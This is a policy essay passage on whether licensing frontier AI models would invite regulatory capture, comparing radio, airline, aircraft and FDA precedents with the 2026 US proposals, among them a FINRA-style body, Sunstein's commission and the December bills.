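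### What larger samples show

A few studies choose their cases without regard to who won. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, examined a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government. Policy had not changed on roughly six in ten after four years, and the side with more money did not win much more often. Most of these issues did not involve an industry asking for its own regulation, but the findings suggest that H&R Block's long wait was fairly ordinary.

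Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) looks more directly at why companies support costly rules. She studied how a group of publicly traded American companies lobbied and spoke publicly about climate change. Companies that stood to pay less than their competitors were more likely to support the rules, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. This is good evidence that the motive is real and fairly widespread, but it doesn't show that the companies got what they wanted or that the rules they supported were bad for the public.

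Carollo and colleagues' work on licensed occupations is the closest thing to a complete record, and it includes occupations that states never regulated. But it does not separate trades that asked for a license and failed from trades that never asked. To estimate how often requests end in capture, someone would have to search old hearings for every industry that asked to be regulated and follow each one for a couple of decades, which nobody seems to have done.

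## How far the precedents apply to frontier AI licensing

Nobody knows how often requests for regulation end in capture, so critics of AI licensing have to argue from particular cases. The strength of their argument depends on how closely AI resembles the industry they choose. Tom Wheeler, who knows radio from experience, has compared it with AI in unusual detail.

### Wheeler's argument from radio

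Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC succeeded the Federal Radio Commission and oversees more than three million licenses. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Wheeler responded to Altman's proposal for a licensing agency. He wrote that a license is an act of exclusion. He had found spectrum licensing anti-competitive because only the chosen companies could take part, and anti-innovative because those companies faced so little competition. He also found that it enriched them by creating near-monopolies.

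His account of what happened next is the best part of the analogy because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to radio. Officials expected broadcasters to provide competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licenses. But the licenses made money, and the industry used the political influence that money brought to weaken or remove those obligations. A company with a license to sell frontier models could do the same.

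However, the three million licenses include amateur radio licenses, which make nobody rich. Amateur operators have to pass an exam and share their frequencies with everyone else who passes. Wheeler's complaint is about exclusive commercial licenses, and the FCC has long issued both kinds.

Wheeler contrasted spectrum licenses with the FCC's rules for devices. The toy Tickle Me Elmo gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet technical standards that protected other people's use of the airwaves. The standards limited the toy's effects but left its design to the manufacturer, and any number of toymakers could meet them. Wheeler wanted government, industry and civil society to develop similar standards together for the effects of AI, and a new federal agency to enforce them. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he accepted the standards and the agency but not the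 license.

Altman and Wheeler disagree less about licensing itself than about whom the rules should cover. Altman's license would have depended on meeting safety standards, and an agency that could take a dangerous model off the market would have much the same power whatever Congress called it. But Altman wanted to license only work above a certain scale, which Wheeler thought would give a few companies a "golden ticket". Wheeler wanted standards for every provider, though a small developer might well prefer Altman's exemption to meeting the same standards as OpenAI.

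By 2026 Wheeler was arguing mainly against letting AI companies supervise themselves. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published that September, considered how to make AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. In another commentary, he and his co-authors wrote that "power does not regulate itself" and asked whether AI companies or democratic institutions would write the rules. Critics who cite him against licensing should add that he wants a regulator with the power to enforce its standards.

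### Which features AI shares with the precedents

| Feature | Radio after 1927 | Airlines under the Board | Aircraft certification | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce resource | Frequencies | None | None | None that a license would assign |
| Cap on numbers | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | No | None proposed |
| Who writes the standard | Congress, in words close to the broadcasters' own | Congress | Federal officials, with manufacturers' help | Undecided |
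| Harm to outsiders | Interference | Little | People on the ground in a crash | Possibly severe |
| Unlicensed substitutes | Pirate stations | Airlines within one state, trains, cars | Hardly any | Open and foreign models |
| Market beforehand | Hundreds of stations | 16 trunk airlines | Many small manufacturers | A few leading developers |

Wheeler concedes that AI models are not scarce in the way the airwaves are, since anyone can download an open one. Chips and electricity may run short, but a license would not allocate them, and suppliers can produce more. The usual justification for limiting the number of licenses therefore does not apply.

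Officials could be allowed to limit the number of AI developers even without a physical shortage to manage. Airspace wasn't scarce, yet Congress let officials limit the number of airlines on the theory that too many would ruin one another. A similar argument could be made that as more AI companies compete, each spends less time on safety, so officials should keep their number small. That may be true, but an agency that adopted the argument would be deciding whether the country needed another developer, and its safety certificate would have become an economic entry license.

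A shortage of examiners can also act as a cap. If an agency has five testing teams and each model takes one team 30 days, the agency can review about 60 models a year. If five incumbents submit ten models each, about ten reviews are left for everyone else. The agency could reduce the problem by reviewing a company's first model before another company's tenth.

Incumbents may have more influence over the content of an AI standard than broadcasters had over theirs, because so few outsiders understand the product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that the people who can test frontier models increasingly work for private companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system of rules, executive review and monitoring almost intact, though he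 sees nothing sinister in this. Writing the companies' system into law gives incumbents the kind of hidden advantage that the local butchers sought, but a newcomer can copy a procedure more cheaply than it could build a slaughterhouse.

The best reason to license AI is the danger it poses to outsiders such as Hugging Face, and the Board's control of fares addressed no comparable danger. More competition would not remove that danger. If a license did, capture that only raised prices might well be only weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But the danger to outsiders doesn't make capture less likely, and if companies captured the agency by getting it to treat them leniently, those outsiders would be harmed.

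Wheeler expected unlicensed competitors to undermine an AI license. The FCC uses vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for pirate radio stations, and it shut down one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler thought open models would make "pirate AI" just as easy. A pirate model would compete with the licensed companies, but it could also cause the harm the license was supposed to prevent.

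Substitutes limit what a licensed company can charge. As an invented example, suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer if a licensed model does it and $80 if a free open model does it, and both cost the same to run. The licensed company can then charge at most $20 above its running costs, even if it has the only license in the country. If the government also bans the open model, the company can charge up to $100.

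A company that wants to exclude competitors would like the license to cover open and foreign models, just as Stigler's butter producers wanted the state to suppress margarine. But a company that fears what those models can do would want the same thing, so we can't infer much about motive from the request alone. We could infer more if the company wanted its competitors' models banned outright and would not accept a test that they might pass.

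The AI market was already concentrated before any licensing law. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports on a panel where Wheeler and other speakers discussed AI policy at a time when control over computing power, data and large models was becoming more concentrated. A few companies can organize more easily than hundreds of radio stations. According to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised a plan by their competitor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in July 2026. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. AI companies still want different things from a license, but they evidently agree on more than one might expect.

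On the other hand, incumbents gain little from a legal barrier if hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. Capture would also be harder to detect in that case. The 79 applications for new trunk airlines showed that the Board was keeping companies out. An AI agency might have no newcomers to refuse, because none could afford to apply.

### Proposals that anticipated capture

Many people who proposed licensing knew about these risks. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licenses, but recognized that the industry might capture such a system. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the industry was already helping to design its own regulation at this early stage.

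Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modeled partly on aircraft certification, would require approval only for the largest AI projects. A company would need permission before a large training run and again before releasing the model. Salvador also wants to filter safe models out of the process early and keep the burden of regulation low, which would help smaller companies.

Approval before training is harder to make fair than approval before release. There is no model to test yet, so officials have to judge the company's plans and its reliability. In Carpenter's 2004 model, familiarity with the company speeds approval, so a newcomer would be at its greatest disadvantage at this stage. The early check may still be necessary if a model can cause harm before its release.

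Carpenter had defended the FDA against the charge of capture, but in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) he and Carson Ezell doubted that its system would suit frontier AI without major changes. A drug is a fixed chemical, but it is hard to say where one AI model ends and another begins. Officials may not know enough about the possible harms to estimate their probability. The harms may also spread from one user to others, and several companies may share responsibility for a single product. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

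Poor tests would also favor incumbents. In the earlier example of Carpenter's model, an unknown firm waited 1.5 years for approval and a familiar firm waited one year. If the variance of the test results doubles and the regulator requires the same certainty, the waits become three years and two years, so the unknown firm's disadvantage grows from six months to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes AI testing as poor, with no settled science, results that don't report their uncertainty, and systems that change between tests.

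### What a threshold does

Proposals that cover only the largest projects need a way to decide which projects are large. Many use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just below 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. With 40 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ and crosses the line.

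A threshold this high exempts most startups. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A $10 million audit would add about 7% to that cost. The startup in the earlier audit example, with $20 million in sales, could hardly afford such a run.

The companies above the threshold may still gain from it. Suppose a challenger just below the threshold expects to earn an extra $8 million from training a larger model. The audit would cost it $10 million, so it doesn't train the model. The incumbents crossed the threshold years ago. An exemption that protects small companies can therefore also discourage them from growing, which benefits the larger companies they might have caught.

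The threshold can also go out of date. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, warned that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $139 million run would cost about $35 million after four years, and the $10 million audit would add 29%. A threshold meant for the largest companies would then cover much smaller ones. Better training methods could also produce dangerous models below the threshold. Officials would have to keep revising it, and companies could lobby over each revision.

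A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as finding serious flaws in software. It tracks the danger more closely, but a developer may not know whether a model crosses it without paying for tests. Lawmakers could instead scale requirements with capability, with cheap tests for moderately capable models and full audits only for the strongest. That would discourage growth less, but it would give companies several thresholds to lobby over.

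### The FINRA-style proposal

The 2026 US proposals differ on who would run the tests and whether a company could release a model without passing them. One is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

Walker (2026), Google's head of global affairs, proposed in June that a federally supervised, industry-backed organization set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. On July 14 Hassabis published a more detailed plan. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of their cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would be required for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

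Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), as reprinted in Claims Journal, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input. The industry would fund the regulator, which would answer to the SEC.

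The companies had a reason to want licensing that was unrelated to startups. In June, according to 杨, US export controls forced Anthropic to take two models offline temporarily, and OpenAI made major changes to one of its models at the government's request. Both companies thought the measures were disproportionate to the danger, and Silicon Valley complained that the government was inconsistent and secretive. Kolko would have recognized the wish for a predictable federal regulator, which would be rational even for a company with no competitors.

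While participation was voluntary, the body would be a form of industry self-regulation under federal supervision. Once companies had to pass its tests, it would be issuing safety certificates. The closest precedent is the state licensing board run by members of the trade. North Carolina's dental board shows that such a board may try to exclude cheaper competitors, especially when no official reviews its decisions.

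Lawfare argues for the FINRA model on the ground that AI risk is a collective action problem, and cites almost a century of supervised self-regulation in finance. Steele (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from the same industry in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. He thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Covino prefers the example of the electric grid, whose self-regulation took decades to develop, and accepts that people will have valid worries about capture and lax standards.

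There has been little public news of the FINRA-style plan since September, and by early October AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord instead. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objected that the accord let the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Lina Khan called big tech's record of self-regulation "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) was milder, arguing that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

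### Sunstein's commission, Sanders's department and the December bills

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, outlined a public agency for AI. The commission would have five members and the power to investigate, demand reports, write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein left open whether it should license anyone and whether AI companies should pay for it.

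Without a licensing power, the commission would most resemble the auto safety regulator that Congress created in 1966, which sets standards for new cars but does not approve each model before sale. A commission that could issue licenses would be closer to the FAA if Congress told it to consider only safety. If Congress instead told it to license whatever served the "public interest", as it told the Federal Radio Commission, the members could consider almost anything, including whether existing companies deserved protection.

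Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in a bill they unveiled on September 23. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

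Approval before deployment is a safety certificate, and its closest precedent is the drug law of 1962. Developers behind the leaders could use the pause to catch up, at least as far as the limit. But nobody could release anything better than the leaders' existing products, so the pause's effect on competition would depend largely on whether those products needed approval too. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect their employers' profits. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

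More bills had appeared by December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious ones: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would, in effect, turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. An informal approval process with no published standard may be the worst arrangement for a newcomer, who cannot know what officials want and has no established relationship with them.

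| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of regulation | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | White House review reported in July, little news since September | Supervised self-regulation, then a safety certificate | Licensing boards run by the trade |
| AI Regulatory Commission | Sunstein's outline, not a bill | Safety standards, with licensing left open | Auto safety act of 1966 |
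| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled in September, long odds | Pause, then a safety certificate | Drug amendments of 1962 |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Safety certificate | Aircraft certification |

None of the four makes a license depend on whether the market needs another developer, so the Civil Aeronautics Board is a poor precedent for them as written.

Anthropic's request has also become more like a license. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei suggests letting the government block training or releases. He also proposes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. As with Amodei's earlier speed limits, the effect would depend on whom the pause covered. A competitor four months behind but otherwise just as fast could catch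 up within two generations if it didn't have to pause.

The bills also offer a way to test whether the companies wanted uniform rules. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have let the federal government block models and would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. If companies that backed a law like the Senate draft now oppose laws like the December bills, they probably wanted uniform rules at least as much as safety checks.

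### Safeguards against capture

An obvious safeguard is to stop AI companies from paying the people who judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities got top grades. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes funding the standards-writing only with money from outside the industry, while AI companies help pay for shared testing equipment. If Congress provides the outside money each year, companies can lobby to cut it, as Roosevelt feared the meatpackers would. A compulsory levy is steadier, although companies can lobby over that too.

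In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. But manufacturers pay it for tests too, so who pays can't fully explain its better reputation. Insurers helped establish it, and they had to pay when a product caused a fire. AI insurers might one day demand honest tests for the same reason, but Lorica points out that they still have little historical data for pricing the risk. Until then, the regulator could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them, provided there were enough qualified ones.

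Rules about who sits on the board can help too. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry representatives. Such boards can still suffer from what the Council on Foreign Relations article calls "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually change the board's priorities. Gadinis recommends international accounting standards as a model. In 2001 the board that wrote them became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation. Securities regulators later got a veto over appointments. Getting that far took more than a quarter of a century, and the SEC first had to refuse to recognize the old board's rules. AI companies might not be under the same pressure to agree.

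A regulator that is independent of the industry can still be controlled by the president. Gadinis writes that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A company that won over the president might not need to persuade the agency. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without good cause, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. However, political control has some advantages. The Civil Aeronautics Board might have protected the airlines for longer without a president willing to appoint Alfred Kahn.

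Auditors also need a legal right to see unreleased models. Companies usually grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, so an auditor who causes trouble may not be invited back. Guaranteed access would fix that, but it would also make the auditing body a major target for spies. The secrecy needed to protect the models would make it harder for the public to notice if the auditors had become too friendly with the companies.

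The agency could counter some of that secrecy by publishing the results of applications, including how long each applicant waited, how many models it had submitted before and the reasons for any refusal. Researchers could then check whether experience with the agency explained the incumbents' advantage, as Carpenter's model predicts. With perhaps a dozen applicants a year, though, this might take them a decade.
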